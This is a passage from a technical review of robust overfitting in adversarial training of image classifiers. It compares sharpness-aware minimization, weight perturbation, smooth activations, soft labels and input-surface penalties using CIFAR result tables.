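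In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) tested whether sharpness-aware minimization makes networks robust without training on adversarial examples. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with ten-step PGD, using perturbation budgets at most a quarter of the usual size.

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 1/255 (%) | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 2/255 (%) |
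|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.6 | 39.6 | 8.9 |
| SAM, r = 0.4 | 94.7 | 56.1 | 15.6 |
| AT, ε = 1/255 | 93.7 | 86.4 | 75.5 |
| AT, ε = 8/255 | 84.2 | 81.5 | 78.4 |

SAM gives some robustness without lowering clean accuracy, but much less than AT does. Even AT with a training budget of 1/255, which lowers clean accuracy by less than one point, is far more robust. Under attacks with a budget of 2/255, SAM's advantage over ordinary training is already down to 6.7 points.

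The improvement also holds under a stronger attack. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) used AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 32/255, again a quarter of the usual one. On CIFAR-10, SAM with r = 0.4 raised robust accuracy from 31.7% to 51.8%, while AT reached 84.8%. On CIFAR-100, SAM raised it from 11.4% to 25.4%, while AT reached 57.5%. The effect of the radius is less certain, because two tables in the paper give 47.8% and 57.8% for the same SAM setting on CIFAR-10.

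Wei and colleagues (2023) explain the gain with a simple linear classifier. One input feature agrees with the label with probability p and is too large for an attacker to reverse. A further d features each carry a weak signal of strength η, which an attacker can reduce. The weight on the robust feature, relative to the others, is

ln( p / (1 − p) ) / 2η after ordinary training, and

ln( p / (1 − p) ) / 2(η − ε) after AT.

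With p = 0.9, η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, AT doubles this weight from about 11 to 22. By the paper's formula, SAM with a weight perturbation of 0.05 multiplies it by only 1 + (2/3) × 0.05², an increase of less than 0.2%. Even that is too high, because the derivation omits a factor of 1/(2d), where d is the number of weak features. The correct multiplier is about 1 + 0.05²/(3d), which approaches 1 as d grows. The model shows that SAM and AT can push a classifier in the same direction, but it doesn't explain gains as large as those in the experiments.

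*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) suggests a more limited role for SAM. The paper separates adversarial examples that alter features found in the data from "adversarial bugs", which fool the network without altering those features. SAM reduced the number of bugs but didn't increase the size of the perturbation needed to alter the features.

SAM may not help by flattening the average loss. *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (2024) notes that using one perturbation for a whole batch improves on SGD only if the batch is small. SAM works best with a separate perturbation for each example. If the flatness of the average loss were responsible, large batches should work at least as well, since they estimate that loss more accurately. AWP, however, improves robustness with one perturbation per batch, so the two methods may work for different reasons.

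Experiments with SAM alone can't show whether sharpness causes robust overfitting, because they don't involve adversarial training. They do make it more plausible that AWP raises peak robust accuracy for reasons unrelated to the late decline, because they suggest that perturbing the weights can give a network some robustness even without adversarial examples.

### What a combined change can prove

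AWP changes both the flatness of the loss and how closely the network fits its training images. It also changes the weights themselves. Wu and colleagues found that weights in the deeper layers were smaller and more evenly distributed around zero than after plain AT. When AWP reduces robust overfitting, the experiment shows that the overfitting isn't inevitable for that network and dataset, and that something AWP changes has an effect on it, but not which change is responsible.

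Chen and colleagues smooth the network's targets and average its weights in the same run, so the combined result can't be credited to a flatter loss in weight space alone. To separate the effects, a study needs to compare plain adversarial training, each method alone and both together, and measure flatness in all four cases. If either method prevents robust overfitting without flattening the loss, flattening isn't necessary to prevent it.

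A study of AWP would also have to account for training robustness, the share of attacked training images a network classifies correctly. One approach is to save checkpoints of plain AT and AWP throughout training and compare those with equal training robustness. If the AWP checkpoints are flatter and more robust on test images, AWP's benefit can't come only from fitting the training images less. If the difference in test robustness disappears, flatness adds little to that explanation. Even a positive result wouldn't rule out other differences between the networks, such as the size of their weights, as the cause.

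Recent work uses these methods in more complex systems, where such comparisons are harder. *SAFE* (2026) adds one-step AWP to adversarial training for brain–computer interfaces, with the data spread across several devices. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), which studies fine-tuning of models that process images and text, describes AWP as a way to regularise flatness. A gain in these systems can show that a combination of methods is useful without showing that a flatter loss caused the gain.

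Flatness can also change when nobody targets it. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025) compares centralised training with decentralised training among several agents. Under mild attacks, with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255 or an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255, the decentralised methods tended to find flatter solutions. The paper examines the final networks and leaves open whether flatter ones are always more robust.

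*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes BETA-AT, a method in which the attack and the training step optimise different objectives. On CIFAR-10, its best and last checkpoints were similarly robust, but its best checkpoint was only about as robust as those of existing methods. Changing the attack's objective can therefore remove the decline in robustness after the best checkpoint without making that checkpoint more robust, and without perturbing the weights. This is evidence against sharpness as the cause of the decline only if BETA-AT doesn't also flatten the loss indirectly.

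## Experiments that smooth activations, labels or the input surface

AWP and weight averaging act directly on the weights. Other methods change the network's activation functions, its training labels, or how its loss responds to changes in the image. Several of these methods shrink the drop in robust accuracy from the best checkpoint to the last. However, few experiments measured flatness in weight space, and some methods also change how closely or confidently the network fits its training images.

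### Differentiable activations and low-curvature activations

Each unit in a network passes its input through an activation function. ReLU has a slope of 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so its slope jumps at zero. The slope of a smooth alternative such as SiLU, which is x · sigmoid(x), changes gradually.

Here, an activation is differentiable if its slope never jumps, and its curvature is the largest value of its second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes. These properties are separate. Parametric Swish, x · sigmoid(βx), is differentiable for every β, and its curvature is β/2. At β = 1 it is SiLU, with a curvature of 0.5, and at β = 100 it has a curvature of 50 and is almost ReLU. LeakyReLU, which has slope k for negative inputs, is not differentiable at zero unless k is 1, but at k = 0.9 it is nearly a straight line. Replacing ReLU with SiLU changes both properties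 at once, so that comparison alone can't show which one matters.

In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) argue for differentiable activation functions. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a single-step attack and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, then tested it with 200-step PGD. Replacing ReLU with SiLU raised robust accuracy from 33.0% to 42.3% and clean accuracy from 68.8% to 69.7%. They attribute the gain to better gradients, and tested this by keeping ReLU in the forward pass but using the slope of a smooth function to compute gradients. Robust accuracy rose to 34.5% when only the attack used the smooth slope, 35.8% when only the weight updates did, and 36.9% when both did. Because the forward pass still used ReLU, the loss at any given weights was unchanged, so these gains came from a better search over the same surface. In the run with smoother weight updates,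 the training loss also fell, from 2.71 to 2.59.

Xie and colleagues also tested ELU, which equals α(eˣ − 1) for negative inputs and has a jump in slope at zero unless α is 1. Raising α from 1 to 2 cut robust accuracy by 7.9 points, while CELU, a version without the jump, lost only 0.5 points. The two functions also differ in curvature, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of differentiability. At α = 2, the second derivative just below zero is 2 for ELU and 0.5 for CELU.

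Xie and colleagues compare final accuracies rather than the best and last checkpoints, so their results don't show whether smooth activations reduce robust overfitting. Their evidence of a smoother loss is a plot around a randomly chosen image, which shows how the loss varies with the input, not the weights.

*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2021) compared checkpoints of ResNet-18 networks trained for 200 epochs with ten-step PGD and tested with 20-step PGD. Mish and GELU are smooth functions similar to SiLU. LiSHT, x · tanh(x), looks like a V with a rounded tip. The curvatures in the table follow from the functions' formulas.

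| Activation | Curvature | CIFAR-10, training, last (%) | CIFAR-10, test, best (%) | CIFAR-10, test, last (%) | CIFAR-100, training, last (%) | CIFAR-100, test, best (%) | CIFAR-100, test, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 2.0 | 92.3 | 50.3 | 47.2 | 93.6 | 22.5 | 18.6 |
| ReLU | unbounded | 82.5 | 51.1 | 49.3 | 79.9 | 25.9 | 18.8 |
| GELU | 0.80 | 65.5 | 50.2 | 49.3 | 58.0 | 26.3 | 21.6 |
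| Mish | 0.64 | 57.0 | 49.6 | 49.2 | 39.7 | 25.9 | 24.3 |
| SiLU | 0.50 | 56.2 | 49.4 | 48.9 | 37.8 | 25.8 | 24.3 |

The CIFAR-100 results are the stronger evidence, because SiLU cuts the drop from 7.1 points to 1.5 and reaches almost the same peak as ReLU. On CIFAR-10 the drop shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the SiLU network is slightly less robust than the ReLU one at both checkpoints. The 1.8-point drop also left little overfitting to remove, whereas other groups found drops of about seven points with similar ReLU networks.

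LiSHT is differentiable, yet on CIFAR-10 it overfits more than ReLU. Differentiability isn't necessary for a small generalisation gap either. When Singla and colleagues raised LeakyReLU's negative slope from 0 to 0.5, the gap at the end of training fell from 33.0 points to 4.0, although the function was still not differentiable at zero. Nearly all of this change came from robust training accuracy, which fell from 82.5% to 52.7%, while robust test accuracy fell only from 49.5% to 48.7%.

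Results for parametric Swish show that a larger gap doesn't always come with a larger drop. Raising β from 0.5 to 10 widened the final gap from 1.8 points to 38.6 but raised final test robustness from 45.2% to 50.6%. With early stopping, the β = 10 network beat ReLU by 0.33 points, which puts its best checkpoint at about 51.4% and its drop at about 0.8 points. It therefore had a larger gap than ReLU but less than half the drop. The gap also doesn't depend on curvature alone. LiSHT and parametric Swish with β = 4 both have a curvature of 2, but their gaps are 45 and 33 points, possibly because the slope of LiSHT changes by about twice as much in total, from −1 to 1.

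Singla and colleagues also measured smoothness with respect to the input. They computed the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the network's output with respect to the image, and found higher values for activations with more curvature. They argue that this matters because curvature can bring the decision boundary closer to the image. Suppose the network's score must change by c to flip the prediction, and a step of length δ changes it by gδ + ½νδ², where g is the slope and ν the curvature. With g = c = 1, the boundary is 1 away if ν is 0, but only 0.5 away if ν is 4. This explains why a curved function may be easier to attack, but it applies equally to training and test images, so it doesn't explain why robust accuracy declines late in training on test images alone.

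### Why SiLU networks can still overfit

Stutz and colleagues found robust overfitting with every activation they tried, and their SiLU network still lost 6.3 points of robust accuracy. This seems to contradict Singla and colleagues, who found a drop of half a point with the same kind of network on the same dataset.

The SiLU network that fitted its training data more closely also overfitted more. Singla and colleagues' SiLU network correctly classified 56% of attacked training images, far fewer than their ReLU network, and overfitted mildly. Stutz and colleagues' SiLU network classified 94% correctly, slightly more than their ReLU network, and overfitted severely. Flatness explains this difference less simply, because in Stutz and colleagues' networks SiLU was sharper than ReLU on average but flatter in the worst case.

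It isn't clear why SiLU limited the fit in one experiment and not in the other. The learning-rate schedules differed, and Singla and colleagues set aside a tenth of the training images for validation. In Xie and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, SiLU also had a training error 4.1 points higher than ReLU's, and it was less robust. They note that adversarial training on this dataset is very sensitive to the settings. Low curvature thus seems to reduce overfitting when it keeps the network from fitting its training images, which it doesn't always do.

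More recent work suggests that very low curvature also reduces robustness. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied the curvature of three families of smooth activations, including parametric Swish. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at curvatures between 4 and 10 across two network sizes, two datasets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and three training methods. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it was about 54.5% to 54.8% at a curvature of 7, compared with 51.4% for ReLU, 51.7% for GELU and 48.1% for SiLU. Each setting had only one training run, but chance is an unlikely explanation because robustness varied with curvature in a similar way in all three families.

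This fits the parametric Swish results better than the two titles suggest. Singla and colleagues found the highest final test robustness at β = 10, which gives a moderate curvature of 5, within the range that Yu and colleagues (2026) recommend. The generalisation gap is smallest at low curvature.

Yu and colleagues explain the peak by flatness in weight space. They measured the typical size of the Hessian's diagonal entries and found the lowest values at curvatures between 4 and 10. However, they measured it in networks trained without attacks, and flatness of the ordinary loss correlated only weakly with adversarial test loss in Stutz and colleagues' networks. Their formula also fits robust overfitting poorly. For a network with one hidden layer and a squared loss, the diagonal entry for a hidden weight is

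(vσ′(z)x)² + (f − y) · vσ″(z)x²,

where x is the input, z the unit's total input, σ the activation, v the outgoing weight, f the output and y the target. The activation's curvature σ″ appears only in the second term, multiplied by the error f − y. This error shrinks as the network fits its training images, so the term should matter least late in training, when robust overfitting occurs. Yu and colleagues report robustness for each curvature but no drop from best to last.

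### How a softer label limits confidence

A classifier's training target is usually a one-hot label, which gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. A softened label moves some of that probability to the other classes. With target probabilities q and predicted probabilities p, the cross-entropy loss is −Σ qⱼ ln pⱼ. The table compares two targets for a picture of a cat, where the classes are cat, dog and ship.

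| Predicted probabilities | Loss with target (1, 0, 0) | Loss with target (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.02 | 0.94 |

With the one-hot target, a larger score for "cat" always lowers the loss, so training keeps increasing it. With the softened target, the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the target, which happens when the score for "cat" exceeds each of the others by ln 8, or about 2.1. Any larger lead raises the loss.

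This limit alone can make a network look flatter, because measured flatness depends on confidence. For example, suppose a network predicts (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for the cat, and a copy whose final-layer weights and biases are 0.45 times as large predicts (0.80, 0.10, 0.10). The two networks choose the same class for every input. If a change to the earlier layers swaps the scores for "cat" and "dog", both networks get the image wrong. With the one-hot label, the first network's loss rises from 0.02 to 4.61 and the second's rises from 0.22 to 2.30. The second network therefore looks less than half as sharp, even though it starts with a higher loss.

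This may be why label smoothing flattened the loss in Stutz and colleagues' experiments much more than it reduced the drop in robust accuracy. Label smoothing takes the same amount of probability from every correct class and spreads it evenly.

### Labels from an earlier or averaged network

Self-distillation takes its soft labels from another version of the same network, called the teacher. These labels can reflect that a particular cat looks more like a dog than like a ship. Chen and colleagues distill from two teachers, one trained on clean images and one on attacked images, and also use weight averaging.

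Li and Spratling (2022), in *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization*, reran this method on CIFAR-10 with and without weight averaging. With plain AT, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.5% at the best checkpoint to 40.4% at the last, a drop of 6.1 points. Distillation alone reduced the drop to 1.8 points, and adding weight averaging reduced it to 0.3. Most of the reduction came from the distilled labels, although they didn't run weight averaging alone. The loss around test images was also smoother with distillation. Li and Spratling didn't measure flatness in weight space, so their results can't show whether the labels worked by flattening the loss there.

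Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, use a running average of the weights as the teacher instead of training a separate one. Their method, ADR, builds each label in three steps.

1. Divide the teacher's scores for the clean image by a temperature τ before turning them into probabilities. A higher temperature gives more even probabilities, and an infinite one would give ordinary label smoothing.
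2. Choose how far to trust the teacher. The weight λ is the same for every image that the teacher classifies correctly. If the teacher prefers a wrong class, λ falls by the difference between the probabilities of that class and the correct one.
3. Mix the teacher's probabilities and the one-hot label in the proportions λ and 1 − λ.

If λ is 0.8 and the teacher assigns an image of a cat the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), with "cat" listed first, the label becomes (0.60, 0.24, 0.16). If the teacher instead assigns (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), λ falls to 0.6 and the label becomes (0.58, 0.30, 0.12), so "cat" still has the highest probability. During training on CIFAR-10, λ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 and the temperature falls from 2.5 to 2, so the labels depend more on the teacher as it improves. Both the attack and the weight update use these labels.

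The next table gives robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack.

| Dataset | Training method | Best (%) | Last (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AT | 48.8 | 43.2 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | AT with ADR | 50.4 | 47.2 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 50.1 | 48.2 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES with ADR | 51.0 | 50.4 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | AT | 25.0 | 19.7 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | AT with ADR | 26.9 | 24.2 | 2.6 |
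| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 24.7 | 23.8 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES with ADR | 26.4 | 25.2 | 1.3 |

ADR roughly halves the drop for plain AT and raises the best checkpoint by one to two points. But with TRADES on CIFAR-100, the drop grows slightly. TRADES already trains the network to match its own predictions on clean images, which are a kind of soft label, so ADR may have less to add there.

Wu and colleagues (2023) also plotted the adversarial loss on test images as the weights moved in a random direction, using filter normalisation and new attacks at each step. The ADR network had a flatter curve and a higher loss. They used one-hot labels, but this doesn't remove the effect of confidence, and the less confident network in the cat example shows the same pattern. Rescaling both networks' scores to the same average confidence before plotting would be a fairer test. Lower confidence can't be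 the whole benefit of ADR, though, because ADR improves accuracy under AutoAttack, and rescaling the scores wouldn't change the predicted class.

ADR's benefit overlaps with the benefit of methods that act on the weights. On CIFAR-10, ADR adds 1.6 points to plain AT at the best checkpoint but only 0.5 to AT with both weight averaging and AWP. On CIFAR-100, the gains are 1.9 and 1.1 points. The methods may be correcting the same sharpness, or they may all be preventing the network from fitting its labels too confidently. One reason to soften labels is that the original label may be wrong for an attacked image, which would make label noise a separate cause of robust overfitting.

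### Robust overfitting as a product of the clean loss

Li and Spratling look for the cause in the input surface. They split the adversarial loss into two parts:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + { ∇ℓ(x)·δ + ½ δᵀ∇²ℓ(x)δ }.

The first part is the clean loss. The part in braces is the loss added by the attack, which depends on the slope and curvature of the loss around the image. On this view, adversarial training is ordinary training plus a penalty on slope and curvature. Li and Spratling argue that the ordinary training causes robust overfitting and the penalty limits it.

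They support this by comparing ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10. In both, the difference between the attack's damage on training images and on validation images grew during training, and it grew more in ordinary training. The usual robust accuracy figures don't show this because an ordinary network has almost no robust accuracy to lose. After the first learning-rate cut, the slope of the loss also diverged between training and validation images.

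Li and Spratling then changed the balance between the parts in two ways. In single-step adversarial training, they subtracted a fraction α of the clean loss, so that training minimised ℓ(x + δ) − αℓ(x). In ordinary training, they added a penalty on the squared length of the input gradient. The gap between training and test adversarial loss shrank as they increased either α or the weight of the penalty.

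A shrinking gap is weak evidence because at α = 1 a network that gives the same output for every image would have zero remaining loss. Subtracting the clean loss also removes part of the incentive to fit the training images, so this experiment has the same problem as strong weight perturbations. Li and Spratling acknowledge that they haven't explained why minimising the clean loss should cause robust overfitting.

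Their second explanation is a feedback loop. As the input surface becomes more curved, PGD finds less damaging perturbations. Training on these weaker perturbations penalises slope and curvature less, so the surface becomes even more curved. They measured the training attack's effectiveness by dividing the rise in loss it caused by the rise caused by 50-step PGD. For example, if the training attack raises a loss from 0.5 to 1.4 and 50-step PGD raises it from 0.5 to 1.5, the training attack is 90% effective. Effectiveness fell steadily during training as curvature increased.

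They also tested the two halves of the loop separately. They trained a robust network for one epoch on deliberately weakened perturbations, which made its input surface more curved. When they made the surface more curved, including by adding random noise to the weights, attacks became less effective, single-step attacks more so than ten-step ones. Both halves of the loop therefore seem real, but these tests don't show how much of the usual drop the loop causes.

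### Penalties on the input surface

Li and Spratling designed a penalty, AdvLC, to smooth the input surface during adversarial training. For each image and class, it takes the absolute difference between the scores for the clean and attacked versions. It sums the largest tenth of these differences in the batch, multiplies the sum by a constant, and adds the result to the adversarial loss. Because it reuses the attack already computed for training, it lengthens ten-step training by only about 3%.

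They compared it with several earlier penalties. IGR penalises the slope of the loss. CURE penalises the change in slope between an image and a nearby point, and GradAlign penalises the change in the slope's direction. LogitAlign and Consistency match the network's outputs on attacked versions of neighbouring or differently augmented images. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the slope and curvature of the loss around test images at the end of training. Slope is the sum of the absolute values of the input gradient's entries, and curvature is the sum of the 20 largest Hessian eigenvalues in absolute value.

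| Added to ten-step AT | Best (%) | Last (%) | Drop (points) | Input slope | Input curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.5 | 40.4 | 6.1 | 30.9 | 0.117 |
| IGR | 46.5 | 41.9 | 4.6 | 21.2 | 0.051 |
| CURE | 46.2 | 42.4 | 3.9 | 17.9 | 0.020 |
| GradAlign | 45.0 | 39.0 | 6.1 | 28.3 | 0.063 |
| LogitAlign | 46.6 | 43.4 | 3.2 | 22.0 | 0.038 |
| Consistency | 48.1 | 47.7 | 0.5 | 14.8 | 0.026 |
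| Self-distillation | 47.9 | 46.2 | 1.8 | 19.4 | 0.050 |
| Self-distillation and weight averaging | 49.6 | 49.3 | 0.3 | 16.8 | 0.042 |
| AdvLC | 48.7 | 45.1 | 3.6 | 18.0 | 0.033 |
| AdvLC and weight averaging | 50.6 | 49.7 | 0.8 | 13.9 | 0.018 |

Nearly every method that smooths the input surface also reduces the drop. Across the ten rows, the drop has a correlation of about 0.87 with the slope and 0.65 with the curvature. But CURE's drop is 12 times as large as that of self-distillation with weight averaging, even though its curvature is less than half as large. GradAlign nearly halves the curvature without reducing the drop. Low curvature around the image is therefore not enough to prevent robust overfitting, which is evidence against the feedback loop as a full explanation.

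The slope does better, but it may be a result of robust overfitting rather than a cause. Cross-entropy has a steep slope on images the network gets confidently wrong, and robust overfitting produces more of these among the test images. Li and Spratling don't report robust training accuracy for these networks, so we can't tell from the table whether the results come from a smoother surface or a looser fit to the training images. They also used test images to choose the best checkpoint, which slightly inflates the "best" column.

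AdvLC by itself removes about 40% of the drop. At the best checkpoint, it raises robust accuracy by 2.2 points but lowers clean accuracy by about two points. The largest reductions in the drop come from methods that also add augmentation, softer labels or weight averaging.

### Loss smoothing in single-step training

Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, study catastrophic overfitting in training against sparse attacks, which can change a few pixels by any amount. A PreAct ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a one-step sparse attack had 0.0% robust accuracy against a strong attack on 20 pixels, compared with 36.2% when trained with a 20-step attack. The one-step attack changed the wrong pixels, so adjusting the size of its perturbations didn't help.

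Zhong and colleagues extend Liu and colleagues' argument about kinks to sparse perturbations, which can be farther apart and so allow larger jumps in the weight gradient. With the usual training budget of 120 pixels, two perturbations can change entirely different pixels and be up to about 27 apart in Euclidean distance, compared with about 3.5 under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They also measured the Hessian in weight space and found larger top eigenvalues for sparse attacks than for the other kinds of attack, even when the sparse attacker could change only one pixel.

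They smooth the loss with soft labels and by mixing in the clean loss:

(1 − α) ℓ(x) + α max ℓ(x + δ).

The theorem's upper bound on gradient jumps is lower for smaller α. The bound is loose, because it stays above zero even at α = 0, where there is no attack and the assumptions rule out any jump. In the experiments, mixing in the clean loss raised robust accuracy only to 2.6%, while soft labels based on past predictions raised it to 29.3%. The best combination, which also used TRADES and random noise, reached 63.0%, close to the 65.5% from 20-step training with similar additions.

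Adding the clean loss is the reverse of what Li and Spratling did to reduce robust overfitting. The two methods address different failures, so their results don't conflict, but they show that a remedy for one failure isn't evidence about the other. Zhong and colleagues don't test whether their method reduces the gradual decline seen in multi-step training.

In June 2026, Teymourian and colleagues described a related distortion of the input surface in single-step training, where the network is robust to perturbations of the size used in training but not to some smaller ones. They prevented catastrophic overfitting by adapting the attack's step size to the estimated curvature.

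## Experiments that point to other causes

Robust overfitting also changes when researchers alter which images a network learns from, which labels it learns, or how fast it learns. These experiments suggest causes with no obvious connection to the shape of the loss surface. Such a cause could still act by making the loss surface sharper, or the sharpness could be a by-product. Distinguishing the two requires measuring flatness while changing the proposed cause, and few of these experiments do that.

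### Removing training images with small losses

In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) first trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ perturbation budgets from 0 to 10/255. With small budgets, test robustness did not decline, and most attacked training images had small losses. With large budgets, test robustness declined, and many attacked training images had small losses while many others had large ones.

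Either the large-loss or the small-loss images could be responsible, so they removed each group in turn at a budget of 8/255. Removing the large-loss images starting around epoch 100, just before the decline, did not prevent it. Removing the small-loss images from the start of training eliminated the decline. They found the same on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with a Wide ResNet, and under an ℓ2 budget.

An image stops contributing to the weight updates whenever its loss falls below the threshold, so training on that image can't push its loss much lower. This amounts to early stopping for individual images, and it limits how closely the network can fit the training set. A looser fit could also flatten the loss landscape, but Yu and colleagues did not measure flatness.

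They also split the small-loss images into those whose losses were already small before the learning-rate cut at epoch 100 and those whose losses became small afterwards. The second group caused most of the decline. They tentatively suggest that the network becomes more robust during training, so the attack on some images becomes too weak to be useful for training.

### Loss scaling without weight perturbation

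Removing images shrinks the training set, so Yu and colleagues looked for ways to keep small-loss images without letting the network fit them closely. One method perturbs the weights in the direction that raises the loss on those images, much as RWP does. The other, loss scaling, doesn't perturb the weights. If an image's loss ℓ is below a threshold ℓmin, the method multiplies it by ℓmin/ℓ and treats that factor as a constant when computing the gradient. With ℓmin = 1.5, the gradient for an image with a loss of 0.1 is multiplied by 15.

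| Training method (PreAct ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | PGD, best (%) | PGD, last (%) | AutoAttack, best (%) | AutoAttack, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AT | 52.3 | 44.4 | 48.0 | 42.1 |
| Loss scaling | 56.9 | 56.9 | 28.1 | 26.9 |
| Weight perturbation for small-loss images | 58.5 | 57.7 | 50.7 | 50.3 |

Loss scaling alone stops the drop in robust accuracy under PGD and cuts it from 5.9 points to 1.2 under AutoAttack. But the resulting network classifies only 28% of images correctly under AutoAttack, far fewer than plain AT does even after overfitting. On CIFAR-100, its best robust accuracy is lower than plain AT's even under PGD, at 20.1% compared with 28.0%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that loss scaling leaves a network vulnerable to attacks that rescale the class scores, and they present it as a test of what causes robust overfitting, not as a defence.

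The experiment is a weak test because of how loss scaling changes the gradient. The scaled gradient is ℓmin · ∇ℓ/ℓ, which is also the gradient of ℓmin · ln ℓ. Because ln ℓ has no lower limit, training keeps raising the correct class's score however well the network already fits the image. When the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the gradient on that score has a size of 0.01 under ordinary cross-entropy and about 1.5 under loss scaling. Yu and colleagues argue that such large steps prevent a close fit. The large steps may also produce a network on which PGD searches badly, which would explain the gap between the two attacks. The experiment shows that a method can stop the decline under PGD without perturbing the weights, but it provides little evidence about networks that stay robust under stronger attacks.

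### Hard images

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, seem to attribute robust overfitting to hard training images. They ranked images by average adversarial loss over the whole training run and called those with the highest averages hard. They trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on either the easiest, the hardest or a random 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 1,000 from each class.

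In adversarial training, test robustness declined with the random set of images and more severely with the hardest set, but not with the easiest. Adversarial training largely failed on the hardest set, whereas ordinary training on the images hardest for it still gave useful test accuracy. A network trained on the full dataset fitted the easy images first. Later the loss fell fastest on the hard images, and robust test error rose over the same period.

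Liu and colleagues enlarged the training set step by step, starting with the easiest images. Robustness kept improving as they added harder ones, as long as they stopped training early. The harm therefore seems to come more from fitting hard images closely than from including them.

They also measured one kind of smoothness while varying difficulty, using the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the image. Computing it exactly for a deep network is infeasible, so they estimated an upper bound.

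| Training images | Upper bound, ε = 2/255 (×10,000) | Upper bound, ε = 4/255 (×10,000) | Upper bound, ε = 8/255 (×10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 10,000 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 14.5 |
| Random 10,000 | 29.0 | 80.0 | 93.6 |
| Hardest 10,000 | 72.4 | 117.6 | 567.2 |

At the largest budget, the bound for the hardest images is 39 times the bound for the easiest, so fitting hard images is associated with a less smooth function of the input. But the bound also rose throughout training on the easiest images, where robustness did not decline, so a rising bound isn't enough to cause robust overfitting. The bound also doesn't directly measure how flat the loss is with respect to the weights.

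### Memorising one-hot labels

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, also attribute robust overfitting to hard images, but they think the problem is the images' labels. Training with one-hot labels pushes the network toward full confidence even when the attack has moved an image close to the decision boundary. They trained two networks from different random seeds and ranked the training images by adversarial loss in each. The rank correlation was 0.85, which suggests that difficulty depends largely on the image rather than the particular network.

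In "Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training", Dong et al. replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one to test whether networks can memorise attacked images. TRADES still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training images, while plain adversarial training (AT) failed to converge. They attribute the failure to unstable gradients. Near the initial weights, the gradient changed abruptly under plain AT but more gradually under TRADES. Plain AT did converge when they started with the clean loss and phased in the adversarial loss.

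This measures gradient smoothness directly, though only at the start of training. If abrupt gradients caused robust overfitting, TRADES should overfit much less. On SVHN it did, as its accuracy under PGD dropped by 2.5 points, compared with 7.5 for plain AT. But Rice and colleagues found a 6.5-point drop for TRADES on CIFAR-10, so its smoother gradient does not reliably prevent the decline.

The random-label experiment is also one of the few that measure flatness while deliberately changing a proposed cause. Dong, Xu and colleagues compared networks trained on true and random labels using four measures: two based on the size of the weights, one on the curvature of the loss in the input, and one on flatness in weight space. By the first three, a network trained on random labels could look simpler than one trained on true labels. Flatness tracked the robust generalisation gap more reliably.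 Sharpness therefore seems to accompany memorisation, but the comparison can't show whether sharpness itself does harm. It also concerns the gap between training and test robustness, not the drop in test robustness after the best checkpoint.

Temporal ensembling, a proposed remedy for robust overfitting, keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each image and penalises departures from it. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the drop in robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 5.9 points to 1.0 and raised the best robust accuracy from 47.7% to 50.6%. Like other soft-label methods, it limits confidence as well as memorisation.

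### Small losses and hard images can be the same data

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because "small loss" describes an image at one point in training and "hard" describes it over the whole run. An image with a loss of 2.5 at epoch 90 and 0.3 at epoch 190 would count as hard by its average and as a small-loss image by the end. Yu and colleagues found that images like this, whose losses became small only after the learning-rate cut, were the most harmful. Images that were easy from the beginning did little harm in either study.

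Removing large-loss images at epoch 100 should have taken out many of the hardest ones, yet the decline remained. Images of intermediate difficulty may be enough to cause it, since their losses could still fall after the cut. But Dong, Xu and colleagues also tried co-teaching, in which two networks each select small-loss images for the other to learn from, and this reduced the drop under AutoAttack to 1.1 points. Discarding high-loss images can thus help in some set-ups, and neither paper explains why the results differ.

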